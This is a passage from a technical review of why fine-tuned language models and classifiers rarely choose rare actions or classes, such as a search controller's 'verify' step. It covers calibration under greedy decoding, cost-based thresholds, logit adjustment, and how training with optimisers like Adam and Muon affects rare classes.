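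Fine-tuning the larger model on 100 emails raised its accuracy from 0.859 to 0.881 but cut its macro-F1 from 0.703 to 0.521. Macro-F1 was still below 0.703 after fine-tuning on all the training emails. The figures from before fine-tuning come from a single run, but a drop this large suggests that fine-tuning made the model less likely to answer yes.

The logistic regression reached a macro-F1 of 0.903 on this question, far better than either fine-tuned model, so the emails contained enough information for a simple classifier to learn the rarer answer. Aside from the type of model, its advantage may come from giving extra weight to the rarer answer during training and from reading each email in full. The fine-tuning used no such weighting, and the fine-tuned models received at most 1,024 tokens. Lucca lists both differences and the shortage of rare examples as possible reasons for the fine-tuned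 models' weak results overall, but tested none of them.

Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, found the same kind of failure in a different task. Security teams share reports of attacks through MISP, an open-source platform, and experts label each report as a high, medium or low threat. The language model's task was to assign these labels. It takes no action itself, but the task has the same form as next-action prediction, with a long input and one answer from a fixed list. Of the 1,136 training reports, 774 were low (68 per cent), 251 medium (22 per cent) and 111 high (10 per cent). The 486 test reports had almost the same proportions.

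Before fine-tuning, the models often overestimated the danger, answering high or medium for reports that experts had rated low. Always answering low would give an accuracy of 0.683 and a macro-F1 of 0.271 on the test, and only two models beat that macro-F1 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with LoRA on the full training set, even large models answered low in over 90 per cent of test cases, whatever the report contained. Their accuracy looked high, but their macro-F1 was poor.

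The researchers do not report recall for the individual labels in these runs, but their figures allow an upper limit to be calculated for medium and high threats combined. A model that answers low in more than 90 per cent of 486 cases answers medium or high at most 48 times. The test contains 154 reports with one of those two labels, so even if all 48 answers were correct, the model would have missed at least 106 reports, a recall of at most 31 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those answers were presumably wrong. Recall on high threats alone could have been anything from zero to 100 per cent, since the test includes only 47 of them.

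Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi describe the cause as overfitting to the low class. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones, but a model that gives the same answer to nearly every input seems to have learned mostly how common each label is. The low label was seven times as common as high and three times as common as medium, so a report's content would have to favour high over low by more than seven to one for high to become the more probable answer. The label definitions make such strong evidence unusual. Medium covers "credible indicators of compromise or partial evidence" and low covers "weak indicators", and two experts could easily disagree about which one a report fits.

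### Training share and the severity of the failure

Across the studies, how badly models do on a class doesn't follow its share of the training data. Verify and spam made up 1.2 and 1.4 per cent. Verify had about 20 times as many examples, yet every model struggled with it, while the larger email model found spam in most of its runs. Emails that needed a reply made up about 12 per cent of the test data, and the smaller email model sometimes missed them all. Medium and high threats together made up nearly a third of the training data, and models still missed more than two thirds of them.

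The clarity of the cue may be part of the explanation. Spam often has distinctive wording, and pretraining data contains plenty of it. Deciding whether the evidence collected so far is sufficient, or whether an attack deserves a medium rating, requires judgement about the whole input. This explanation fits emails that need a reply less well, because the logistic regression identified them from their words. The fine-tuned models may have failed on these emails because of how they learned or how they turned what they had learned into an answer.

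Larger models aren't reliably better at rare actions. The 4B email model was better than the 0.8B one at finding spam, but when trained on all the emails, it was worse at finding messages that needed a reply. Among the search controllers, increasing the size from 1 billion to 3 billion weights raised macro-F1 only from 0.639 to 0.654, and the larger model was also from a newer generation. These comparisons involve few models and, for the rarest classes, very few test cases.

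The studies also differ in their tasks, models and scoring methods, so they can't be used to find a share of the training data below which a model will fail. The threat-level study comes closest to separating the effect of a class's share from the effect of its count. When the researchers cut the low and medium reports to 111 each, to match the high ones, macro-F1 rose substantially. The number of high-threat reports hadn't changed, so a shortage of them can't have been the only reason the models had almost always answered low.

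## Actions a model has learned but never chooses

Besides a shortage of examples, the way a system turns probabilities into a choice can cause these failures. A model can learn quite accurately how likely a rare action is to be right and still never choose it under greedy decoding, because some other action is always more probable.

### Zero recall in a perfectly calibrated model

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Among all the situations in which it gives verify a probability of 30 per cent, verify is the correct action 30 per cent of the time. Four premises lead from calibration to zero recall:

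1. The model is calibrated.
2. The system uses greedy decoding.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds of verify against search equal the ratio of their training shares multiplied by the likelihood ratio.
4. No input favours verify strongly enough to outweigh the difference in shares.

If all four hold, a common action is more probable than verify in every situation, and the system never verifies.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose that in one kind of situation, verify is correct 30 per cent of the time and search is correct the other 70 per cent. If the model gives verify a probability of *q* there, its average loss is −0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.3, where it is 0.61, compared with 1.39 at *q* = 0.01. A perfectly trained model therefore gives verify a probability of 30 per cent, and greedy decoding selects search every time.

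In the search controller's training data, 40.1 per cent of the actions are search and 1.2 per cent are verify, so the evidence has to favour verify by more than about 33 to 1 before verify becomes more probable than search. Verify must also be more probable than each of the other five actions. A slight gap in the collected documents is probably not strong enough evidence.

In an invented example with the same shares, a calibrated controller learns when verify is more likely to be correct but never chooses it. The controller makes 10,000 decisions, and verify is correct in 120 of them. In 200 situations with a fairly clear sign of trouble, verify has a probability of 30 per cent, which accounts for 60 of the 120. In another 400 situations with a vaguer sign, its probability is 10 per cent, which accounts for 40 more. The last 20 are scattered among the remaining 9,400 decisions. In the 600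 situations with a sign, search is correct whenever verify isn't.

| Rule for choosing verify | Times chosen | Correct | Recall | Precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | – |
| Probability of at least 25 per cent | 200 | 60 | 50% | 30% | −0.8 points |
| Probability of at least 5 per cent | 600 | 100 | 83% | 17% | −4.0 points |

The clearer sign is about 14 times as common among verify cases as among search cases, which is strong evidence but less than the 33 to 1 required. Greedy decoding is the most accurate of the three rules, and no other rule could do better with these probabilities. A developer who compares systems by accuracy alone will therefore choose the one that never verifies. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) derives calibration conditions under which taking the most probable answer is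 the best strategy, where "best" means most often correct. This standard counts a missed check and an unnecessary one as equally bad.

### When the teacher's choice is partly arbitrary

A teacher that samples its outputs can act differently in the same situation. Suppose that in one recognisable kind of state, such as having two documents that partly support an answer, the teacher verifies 30 per cent of the time and searches 70 per cent of the time. The student gets near-identical inputs with different labels, so the most it can learn is the 30/70 split. Given 1,000 such states, the teacher verified in 300 of them, and the table shows three ways the student could use the split.

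| How the student chooses | Times it verifies | Agreement with the teacher | Recall on verify | Precision on verify | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 70% | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | about 300 | 58% | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Always verifying in this state | 1,000 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |

Precision can't rise above 30 per cent however good the training is, because nothing in the input shows which 300 of the 1,000 states the teacher picked for verification. Unless the student verifies more often than the teacher did, its recall can't exceed zero under greedy decoding or 30 per cent under sampling. If the teacher went through the same states again, it would repeat only 30 per cent of its own verifications, so even a perfect copy of the teacher could score low.

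Likewise, if all the uncertainty in the 10,000 decisions above came from the teacher's own randomness, a perfect copy that sampled as the teacher did would match about 22 of the 120 verifications, a recall of 18 per cent. Developers can estimate this ceiling for real data by running the teacher several times from the same recorded states and counting how often it repeats its choice. The student can face the same 30/70 split even when the teacher had a good reason for each choice, if the training input leaves out the reasoning the teacher did privately before acting.

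An arbitrary choice between two acceptable actions often does no harm at a single step, but it can over a whole task, because the teacher may pass through the same kind of state several times. A teacher that verifies 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of verifying at least once in five such states. Its greedy student will never verify, however long the task lasts, so an error that the teacher would probably have caught can survive to the end.

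### Testing whether the model has learned the action

When a model never chooses verify, its chosen actions don't show whether it failed to learn when to verify or learned this but never acted on it. To find out, a developer can rank the test cases by the probability that the model gives to the action name verify, then check whether the cases that called for verify are near the top.

Two standard curves measure the quality of such a ranking. Both come from lowering a threshold step by step and treating every case above it as a verify case. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the fraction of other cases that fall above the threshold. The area under it (AUROC or AUC-ROC) is the probability that a randomly picked verify case ranks above a randomly picked other case. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The precision-recall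 curve plots precision against recall. For a random ranking, the expected area under it (AUPRC) equals the share of verify cases in the data.

In the invented example, the AUROC for verify is 0.90 and the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.21, about 17 times the action's share of 0.012. Recall under greedy decoding is still zero, but the model has clearly learned something about when to verify, and a lower threshold would make use of it. If the AUROC were close to 0.5, lowering the threshold would only add verifications at random. For a rare action, the area under the precision-recall curve is the less encouraging figure, because a model with an AUROC of 0.90 can still have a precision of 17 per cent.

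*MIRROR* (2026) shows this pattern clearly in a radiology model that marks each of 14 findings as present or absent. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model never marked 11 of the 14 as present in any of 12,000 test studies. One of these 11 findings occurred in 2.7 per cent of the studies. For that finding, the model's AUROC was 0.830 and its AUPRC was 0.184, nearly seven times what a random ranking would give. *MIRROR* proposes choosing a separate threshold for each finding on held-out data, rather than using a larger model. Because the model makes a separate yes/no decision for each finding, a rare finding has to reach 50 per cent to be marked as present. When a model chooses among seven actions, a rare action can win with less than 50 per cent if no other action has a higher probability.

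The default rule of picking the more probable answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, can also make a model choose a class too often. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026), the medical language model MedGemma-27B separated abnormal from normal studies with an AUROC of 0.921, but at that threshold it called practically every study abnormal. The best threshold differed greatly from one class to another.

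Recording only the answer a model chooses loses information even when the classes aren't rare. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), language models judged reasoning on two sets of maths problems by answering yes or no. On one of the sets, one model had an AUROC of 0.582 when scored by its answer alone and 0.873 when scored by the probability it gave to yes. Scoring by probability gave a higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 0.145 and 0.29.

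Sometimes the test shows that the model hasn't learned the rare class. In *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners*, Wu, Dwivedi and Leskovec (2025) combined a small language model with a network that reads linked database tables, and tuned the system to answer yes/no questions about the future. One question was whether a website user would post, vote or comment in the next three months. The answer was yes in 5.0 per cent of training cases and 2.74 per cent of test cases, so always answering no would be right in 97 per cent of test cases. Wu and colleagues took their predictions from the probabilities of the yes and no tokens. On such imbalanced tasks, their models usually reached very high accuracy but a low AUC-ROC.

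A low AUC-ROC means that the ranking itself was poor, which no threshold can fix. Wu and colleagues blame the size of language models relative to this kind of data, and they changed the training loss to give less weight to easy examples. They give no scores for models trained without this change, so the extent of the problem and the size of the improvement are unknown. With the changed loss, the AUC-ROC was 0.912 on the question about posting but only 0.667 on whether a customer would click on more than one advertisement. Yes is a rare answer to both questions, and it was correct in 1.54 per cent of the test cases for the second.

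### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

If the ranking is good, the developer still has to decide how low to set the threshold. Suppose an unnecessary check costs $c_n$ and a missed one costs $c_m$, and the model gives verify a probability of *p*. Verifying has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_n$, and not verifying has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Verifying is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_n}{c_n + c_m}$$

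If a missed check and an unnecessary one carry the same penalty, the threshold for verifying is 50 per cent, the same as greedy decoding between two actions. The threshold falls to about 17 per cent if the penalty for a missed check is five times as large, and to about 5 per cent if it is 20 times as large. In the invented example with a ratio of 20, greedy decoding misses all 120 checks, for a total penalty of 2,400 units. Verifying in the 200 clearer situations reduces the total to 1,340, and verifying in all 600 reduces it to 900, but verifying in every situation would raise it to 9,880. With more than two actions, the rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected penalty, which requires estimating the penalty for each kind of mistake.

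*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the ratio of the harms from the two errors by the ratio of the two actions' shares to get a single threshold for how strongly the evidence must favour the rare action. Search's share is 33 times verify's. If a missed check is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the evidence needs to favour verify by only 33/20, or about 1.7 to 1, and a vague sign can easily be that strong.

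Thresholds chosen on a small sample may not carry over to new data. Góngora, Sastre and colleagues (2025), in *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, rated how well a tutor's reply helped a confused maths student, using four questions that could each be answered yes, no or to some extent. Their fine-tuned Qwen model, which has about 0.5 billion weights, chose "to some extent" too rarely under greedy decoding. They therefore wrote rules by hand, such as answering yes only if the probability of yes was above 0.75 and that of no was below 0.15.

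On Góngora and colleagues' development data, the rules raised macro-F1 slightly on two of the four questions (from 0.520 to 0.549 and from 0.533 to 0.542) and lowered it on the other two. Accuracy fell on all four, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The team submitted both versions for two of the questions on the competition's test data, and macro-F1 was lower with the rules on both. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version with rules trained on only 80 per cent of the data. Góngora and colleagues note that the development and test data differed, possibly in their class proportions, and that their thresholds may not generalise.

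Their experiments with a much smaller model, DistilBERT, support the idea that a model can learn a class it never chooses. After three-way training, the model never answered "to some extent". Góngora and colleagues then merged that answer with "no" and trained the model to separate "yes" from everything else. Replies labelled "no" still received lower scores than those labelled "to some extent", although training had treated the two as the same. Applying two cut-offs to that score recovered the third answer and raised macro-F1 on three of the four questions, but accuracy again fell on all four.

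### Logit adjustment

A developer who can't say how bad each kind of mistake is can instead correct for each class's share of the training data. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) replaces accuracy with the balanced error, which is the fraction of cases missed in each class, averaged over classes (one minus the average recall). A class with ten test cases therefore counts as much as one with ten thousand. Choosing the class under which the input is most likely minimises the balanced error. By Bayes' rule, this is the class with the largest value of *P(y | x)/P(y)*, the model's probability divided by the class's share.

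Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting logarithms from logits. If $f_y(x)$ is the logit of action *y* and $\pi_y$ is its training share, the adjusted choice is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \left[ f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y \right]$$

The number *τ* sets the strength of the correction. At 0 the rule is greedy decoding, and at 1 it removes the effect of the shares completely. The correction requires no retraining because it only adds a fixed number to each action's logit.

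In the invented example, verify has a probability of 0.30 and search 0.70 in the 200 clearer situations. Dividing by the shares gives 0.30/0.012 = 25 for verify and 0.70/0.401 = 1.7 for search, so the model chooses verify. A strength of 0.24 would be enough for this, but in the 400 vaguer situations it takes about 0.63. A strength of 0.5 therefore gives a recall of 50 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent, and full strength gives 83 and 17 per cent, the same results as the two thresholds in the earlier table. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning* notes that adjusting the logits and moving the threshold are equivalent with only two classes.

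The full correction is drastic for a very rare action. In a choice between search and verify, it picks verify whenever verify's probability is above about 3 per cent. At that threshold, the model makes 33 unnecessary checks for each useful one. This is right if the developer cares equally about recall on every class and not at all about precision.

Menon and colleagues tested the method on image collections with a few common classes and many rare ones. In one collection, where the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, balanced error fell from 27.2 per cent to 22.6 per cent at full strength, and to 19.1 per cent at the best strength they found. On a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, it fell from 38.7 to 34.0 per cent at full strength, and only slightly further at the best strength. These gains are considerable for a correction that needs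 no training, but balanced error doesn't measure precision, so we can't tell from these results how many false alarms came with them.

Other researchers have measured that drawback. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six training losses for classifying cells by type, including a version of logit adjustment built into training. Logit adjustment improved recall on rare types about as much as the better alternatives, but its precision on them was the lowest of the six. The researchers conclude that it mainly moves the decision threshold and does little to help the model tell the classes apart. Class-balanced loss, a form of class weighting, improved both recall and precision. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a study of classifying Chinese academic texts, found in early experiments that the full correction can improve results on one data split and worsen them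 on another. Its method corrects only some of the rare classes, and only if the imbalance is large enough.

A class's share of the training data may also be the wrong number to divide by. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026), a reference model trained on balanced data was run on the imbalanced training set, and its average probability was lower than the actual share for common classes and higher for rare ones. The paper's method bases its correction on the models' average predictions instead of the raw counts. Menon and colleagues also warn against correcting twice, because adjusting the outputs after training with a logit-adjusted loss will distort the probabilities.

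A similar correction can adjust a model for a known change in how often an action is needed. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, predicting which racing drivers will fail to finish, the rarer answer made up 12.0 per cent of the training cases and 29.5 per cent of the test cases. The odds of that answer were about three times as high in the test, so a developer who knew this beforehand could add the logarithm of three to its logit. This works only if the situations that call for an action look the same in training and in use, an assumption that *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions for rare classes. A few examples may not cover all the forms such situations take, and the correction can't supply the missing ones.

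### Using a second model to correct the answers

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, train a second model to spot a language model's mistakes, without adjusting the language model's probabilities. In their method, LPCORP, a language model with 8 billion weights reads a text such as a patient's hospital notes, writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no. A simple classifier then uses the notes and the reasoning to predict whether the answer is correct. If it predicts that the answer is wrong, the system reverses the answer. The classifier's task is less imbalanced than the original one because the language model's wrong answers are more common than the rare event.

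If the language model is right in a fraction *π* of cases, and the classifier recognises a fraction *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, the accuracy after correction is *πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*. Bulgakov and Turchin give the example of a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and a classifier that recognises 80 per cent of the right answers and 75 per cent of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 78.5 per cent. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same classifier would reduce accuracy to 79.5 per cent, because it would reverse too many correct answers.

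The correction brought only a modest gain on a truly rare event, cardiac arrest, which occurred in 2.3 per cent of the hospital stays that Bulgakov and Turchin tested. It raised F1 from 0.069 to 0.080 and left recall unchanged at 0.425. Precision must therefore have risen only from about 3.8 to 4.4 per cent, so more than 95 per cent of the alarms were still false. Recall rose from 0.16 to 0.453 in predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, but this event was not rare, since more than a fifth of the patients returned.

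An earlier version of the paper reported a much higher F1 of 0.783 for cardiac arrest after correction. Its figures for the uncorrected model can't all be right, because a precision of 0.008 and a recall of 0.425 at that prevalence would mean the model raised more alarms than there were patients. The lower, revised figures are more reliable.

LPCORP provides little evidence on whether fine-tuned models have learned rare actions that they never choose, since its language model was not fine-tuned. The classifier also reads the original notes, so it may have learned to predict the event from them alone, without recovering anything from the language model's reasoning. The method would also need changes to handle seven actions, because a wrong yes can be corrected to no, but ruling out "search" leaves six other possibilities.

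### Problems with reading the probabilities

All of these remedies rely on the model's probabilities, which may be inaccurate. Menon and colleagues point out that neural networks are often badly calibrated, and they suggest rescaling the probabilities first or tuning the strength of the correction on held-out data. If a fine-tuned model consistently underestimates the probability of verify, for example giving 2 per cent where the true figure is 30 per cent, the verify cases still rank above the others, so the AUROC stays the same and a lower threshold will find them. But a threshold calculated from the costs of errors would be wrong, and the developer would have to find a better one by trying several on held-out data with enough rare cases. In a test set with 17 verify steps, like the search controller's, each one changes recall by about 6 percentage points, so the best threshold may depend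 heavily on chance.

Action names that consist of several tokens can also cause trouble. A name's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable name. Suppose a controller can choose between two common actions, "search_web" with a probability of 0.28 and "search_notes" with 0.27, and a rarer one, "verify", with 0.45. If both search names begin with the same token, that token has a probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding picks it and the system searches the web, even though "verify" was the most probable action.

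The solution is to compare the probabilities of all the complete names. Giving each action a single-token code, as Mangannavar and colleagues did with their 21 repair tools, has the same effect with less computation. Góngora and colleagues compared only the probabilities of each answer's first token, which was enough because their three answers began with different tokens.

Models that write out their reasoning before acting are harder to test. Once a model has written that the evidence is incomplete and another search is needed, the probability of search at the next step will be close to 100 per cent. The probabilities at that point depend on the reasoning already written, so they don't show how likely the model was to reason its way to verify. Changing the threshold there could also make the model choose verify right after reasoning that it should search.

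A developer can instead let the model reason about the same situation many times and count how often it ends in each action. If verify comes up in six of 20 attempts, its probability is roughly 30 per cent, and the developer can compare that figure with a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. This takes 20 times as much computation per decision, and it can't detect actions that the model almost never reaches. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit in diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms. Eight small language models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6 per cent of the ultra-rare cases. Even if a confidence score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, at most 46 per cent of the top-scoring 10 per cent of cases would be right, because the score can only select among answers the model has already given.

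If the true probability of verify is 3 per cent, 20 attempts will contain no verification more than half the time. When that happens, the developer can't tell whether the model rarely chooses to verify or has not learned to.

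## How training weakens the signal from rare examples

Lowering a threshold can recover the verify action only if training has taught the model when to verify. Fine-tuning is usually short, and the search controllers were trained on only two passes through their data. A rare example may change the weights very little, because few updates include one and the common examples often push the same weights in the opposite direction.

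### Few updates include a rare example

A neural network learns through many small updates. For each one, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Al-Maamari and colleagues used eight examples per update and made two passes, or epochs, through their 13,194 training steps, for a total of about 3,300 updates.

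A random batch of eight has a 91 per cent chance (0.988⁸) of containing none of the roughly 158 verify examples, so only about 300 of the 3,300 updates include any. Nearly all of those include just one, typically with three search examples and four examples of other actions.

The decision to verify is also a small part of each verify example, because the loss covers every token of the controller's JSON output. If an output has 50 tokens, one of them decides the action, and all are equally hard to predict, that token supplies a fiftieth of the example's loss. At 50 tokens per output, 158 of the training set's roughly 660,000 tokens, or one in 4,200, would record a decision to verify.

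A model soon learns to predict braces and field names almost perfectly, so they add almost nothing to the loss, while a surprising action name adds a lot. Suppose the model gives "verify" a probability of 2 per cent when it is the correct action, which adds 3.9 to the loss. If 30 formatting tokens add 0.01 each and 19 tokens of free text in the other fields add 1 each, the action token supplies about 17 per cent of the total, and most of the loss still comes from the free text.

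A classifier that outputs only an action label, one of seven, avoids this dilution. Yet the Ministral classifier had a lower macro-F1 than the version that wrote JSON. If dilution were the main reason models miss rare actions, the classifier should have done better on them.

The length limit may have weakened the verify examples further. Al-Maamari and colleagues limited texts to 2,048 tokens in training but allowed up to 3,072 in the test. A controller has most reason to check its progress late in a task, when the record of earlier steps is long. Any training text over the limit would have lost part of the evidence or part of the answer, depending on which end the software cut.

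### Common actions dominate the early gradients

With the cross-entropy loss, if the model gives an action a probability of *p*, an example where that action is correct pushes the action's logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and any other example pushes it down in proportion to *p*.

Suppose a model starts by giving each of the seven actions a probability of 1/7, whatever the input. The 158 verify examples push verify's logit up by 6/7 each, a total of 135. The other 13,036 examples push it down by 1/7 each, a total of 1,862. The downward push is nearly 14 times as strong, and it stays stronger until verify's average probability falls to about 1.2 per cent. The model therefore reduces the loss fastest by learning that verify is rare. Learning when verify is correct depends on a much weaker signal, the difference between the few inputs that push its logit up and the many that push it down.

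Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when an update makes the model worse on the rare class. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from the search examples and $g_v$ the gradient from the verify examples. An update moves the weights by $-\eta(g_s + g_v)$, where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For a small update, the loss on the verify examples changes by approximately

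$$-\eta\,\lVert g_v\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

Here *C* is the length of $g_s$ divided by the length of $g_v$, and *α* is the angle between them. The verify loss falls only if 1 + *C* cos *α* is positive. Early in training, *C* is roughly the ratio of search's share to verify's, which is 33. At that ratio, the verify loss rises if the angle is more than about 92 degrees. If the two gradients had equal length, the verify loss would fall at any angle below 180 degrees.

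The angle between the gradients of a search example and a verify example depends largely on how much their inputs overlap. When the inputs are almost the same, the examples push the same weights in opposite directions, so the angle is large. When the inputs have little in common, the gradients are nearly at right angles, and the model can learn the rare action with almost no interference. Overlap therefore slows learning as well as making the correct answer uncertain.

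Francazi and colleagues tested the theory on a two-class problem with 60 common examples for every rare one, using the whole dataset for each update. Within the first epoch, recall rose to 1 on the common class and fell to 0 on the rare class, which they call the "minority initial drop". They then rescaled the gradients so that the two classes had equal influence on each update. After about 200 epochs, this version had passed the ordinary method's best performance over 3,500 epochs.

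Small batches also make the gradient from a rare class noisier, because the random error in a gradient averaged over *n* examples is proportional to 1/√*n*. A batch with a single verify example therefore gives a very unreliable direction for learning to verify. In the experiments with small batches, rescaling the gradients no longer prevented the initial drop, but resampling to put equal numbers of examples from each class in every batch did.

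The drop is temporary because the common class's gradient shrinks as the model learns that class, which gives the rare class more influence on the updates. This takes longer when the imbalance is greater, so the problem is worst in short runs. The search controllers trained for only two epochs, and their learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run. By the time the common actions stopped dominating, the updates may have been too small to teach the model much about verify.

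Francazi and colleagues also point out that gradient length matters, rather than the number of examples. A common action that is hard to learn keeps producing large gradients, so it can outweigh a rare one for longer than their shares of the data suggest.

### Adam reduces the gap between common and rare classes

The experiments behind this theory used plain gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Developers normally fine-tune language models with AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam (an optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates). Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still move at a reasonable speed.

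Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text for *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), treating each possible next token as a class. Gradient descent made little or no progress on rare tokens, while Adam made progress on both rare and common ones. They found the same pattern in image classifiers when they added about 10,000 classes with five images each to a dataset of ten large classes. The difference between the two optimisers remained when every update used the whole dataset, so small batches did not cause it.

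They explain the effect with a toy problem in which each class *k* has its own weight $w_k$, which should reach zero. The loss on each class is half the square of its weight, multiplied by the class's share $\pi_k$. After *t* updates with learning rate *η*, gradient descent has reduced the weight to

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

With the search controller's shares and a learning rate of 1/0.401, the search weight reaches zero in a single update. The verify weight closes 3 per cent of its remaining distance with each update, so it needs about 76 updates to close 90 per cent of the original distance. Raising the learning rate much further would make the search weight overshoot. Kunstner and colleagues also prove that, in a simple classification problem with a separate input for each class, the time gradient descent needs to reach a given low loss on a class is inversely proportional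 to the class's share. Verify would therefore take 33 times as long as search. They prove that under a simplified version of Adam, the time doesn't depend on the share.

These results suggest that AdamW should make fine-tuning much less sensitive to rarity, but the advantage is smaller when most batches contain no rare example. Adam divides a weight's average gradient by the root mean square of its gradients, and the average is much smaller than the root mean square if the gradient is usually zero. The table gives a rough calculation for batches of eight, assuming that one weight responds only to search examples, another responds only to verify examples, and every example produces a gradient of the same size on its weight.

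| | Search weight | Verify weight | Search ÷ verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient (speed under gradient descent) | 0.401 | 0.012 | 33 |
| Root mean square of the gradient | 0.437 | 0.040 | 11 |
| Average ÷ root mean square (speed under Adam) | 0.92 | 0.30 | 3 |

Under these assumptions, Adam narrows the difference in speed from 33 times to about three times. Adam probably helps less in the search controller, because no weight there belongs to verify alone. The LoRA matrices affect all seven actions. The common actions largely determine the typical size of each weight's gradient, so Adam cannot enlarge only the part that comes from verify. Al-Maamari and colleagues trained the controllers with AdamW, and verify remained unreliable.

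Kunstner and colleagues also limit their claim to how fast the training loss falls. A model that fits its few rare examples may still fail on new ones. Their explanation of Adam's overall advantage concerns tasks with thousands of classes, where the rare classes together make up much of the data. If a single class makes up one per cent of the data, the model can fail on it with little effect on the average loss. The loss may therefore fall normally during fine-tuning while the model learns almost nothing about verify.

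More recent work compares Adam with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the update across the directions of a weight matrix instead of treating each weight separately. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tested both on a knowledge task in which some groups of facts were far rarer than others. Models trained with Muon had nearly mastered the rare groups after 5,000 updates, while those trained with Adam kept a lasting gap between common and rare groups. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that small language models trained on children's stories learned to predict both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with Adam.

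*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) offers a possible reason. It trained a small model on artificial text with adjustable imbalance and measured the curvature of the loss, which limits how large an update can safely be. Going from balanced to highly imbalanced text raised the curvature measure from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon. A developer can't assume that Muon would help a search controller, because learning a language from scratch involves thousands of rare tokens and far more updates than fine-tuning on seven actions.

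### When rare classes merge

Another line of theory concerns where training ends up if it continues for a very long time. A classifier's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The final layer stores one vector for each class, and a class's logit is the dot product of its vector and the feature vector. Two classes with identical vectors always receive the same logit, so the model can't tell them apart.

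Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, simplified the problem by ignoring everything below the last hidden layer. In their model, each training example can have any feature vector, within one limit on the average squared length of the feature vectors and another on that of the class vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

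If all classes are the same size, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible. With seven classes, the angle between any two vectors is about 100 degrees. All the examples of a class also end up with the same feature vector. Researchers call this arrangement neural collapse.

As the imbalance between classes grows, the rare classes' vectors move closer together. Once the common classes are larger than the rare ones by a certain factor, the rare classes' vectors become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. This happens because the common classes supply most of the loss, so the loss is lowest when the vectors' limited length is used to separate the common classes from one another, even if none is left to separate the rare ones.

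Fang and colleagues then found the effect in real image classifiers with ten classes, trained for 350 epochs. In a further test, they kept only five or six images in each rare class and added images to the common ones. When the common classes were 1,000 times as large as the rare ones, the rare classes' smaller share of the data lowered accuracy on them, even though their number of examples had not changed.

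In reply, *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) proved that minority collapse doesn't occur if regularisation is weak enough and the imbalance is finite. The paper also points out that a model with merged classes can't label all of its training examples correctly, whereas developers often train classifiers until they make no training errors. As regularisation shrinks towards zero, the best solution gives every training example the same margin between its correct class and any other, however rare the class is. In the paper's experiments, though, networks got less close to this solution as the imbalance increased.

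Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for data with one size of common class and one size of rare class. The rare classes merge when

$$\lambda > \frac{\sqrt{n_B}}{N}$$

Here $n_B$ is the number of examples in each rare class and *N* is the total number of examples. The regularisation strength *λ* is the geometric mean of the penalties on the class vectors and the feature vectors. With five common classes, five rare classes of 100 images each and a strength of 0.005, the formula puts the threshold at 300 images per common class, only three times as many as in each rare class. An image classifier trained with these settings confirmed the prediction.

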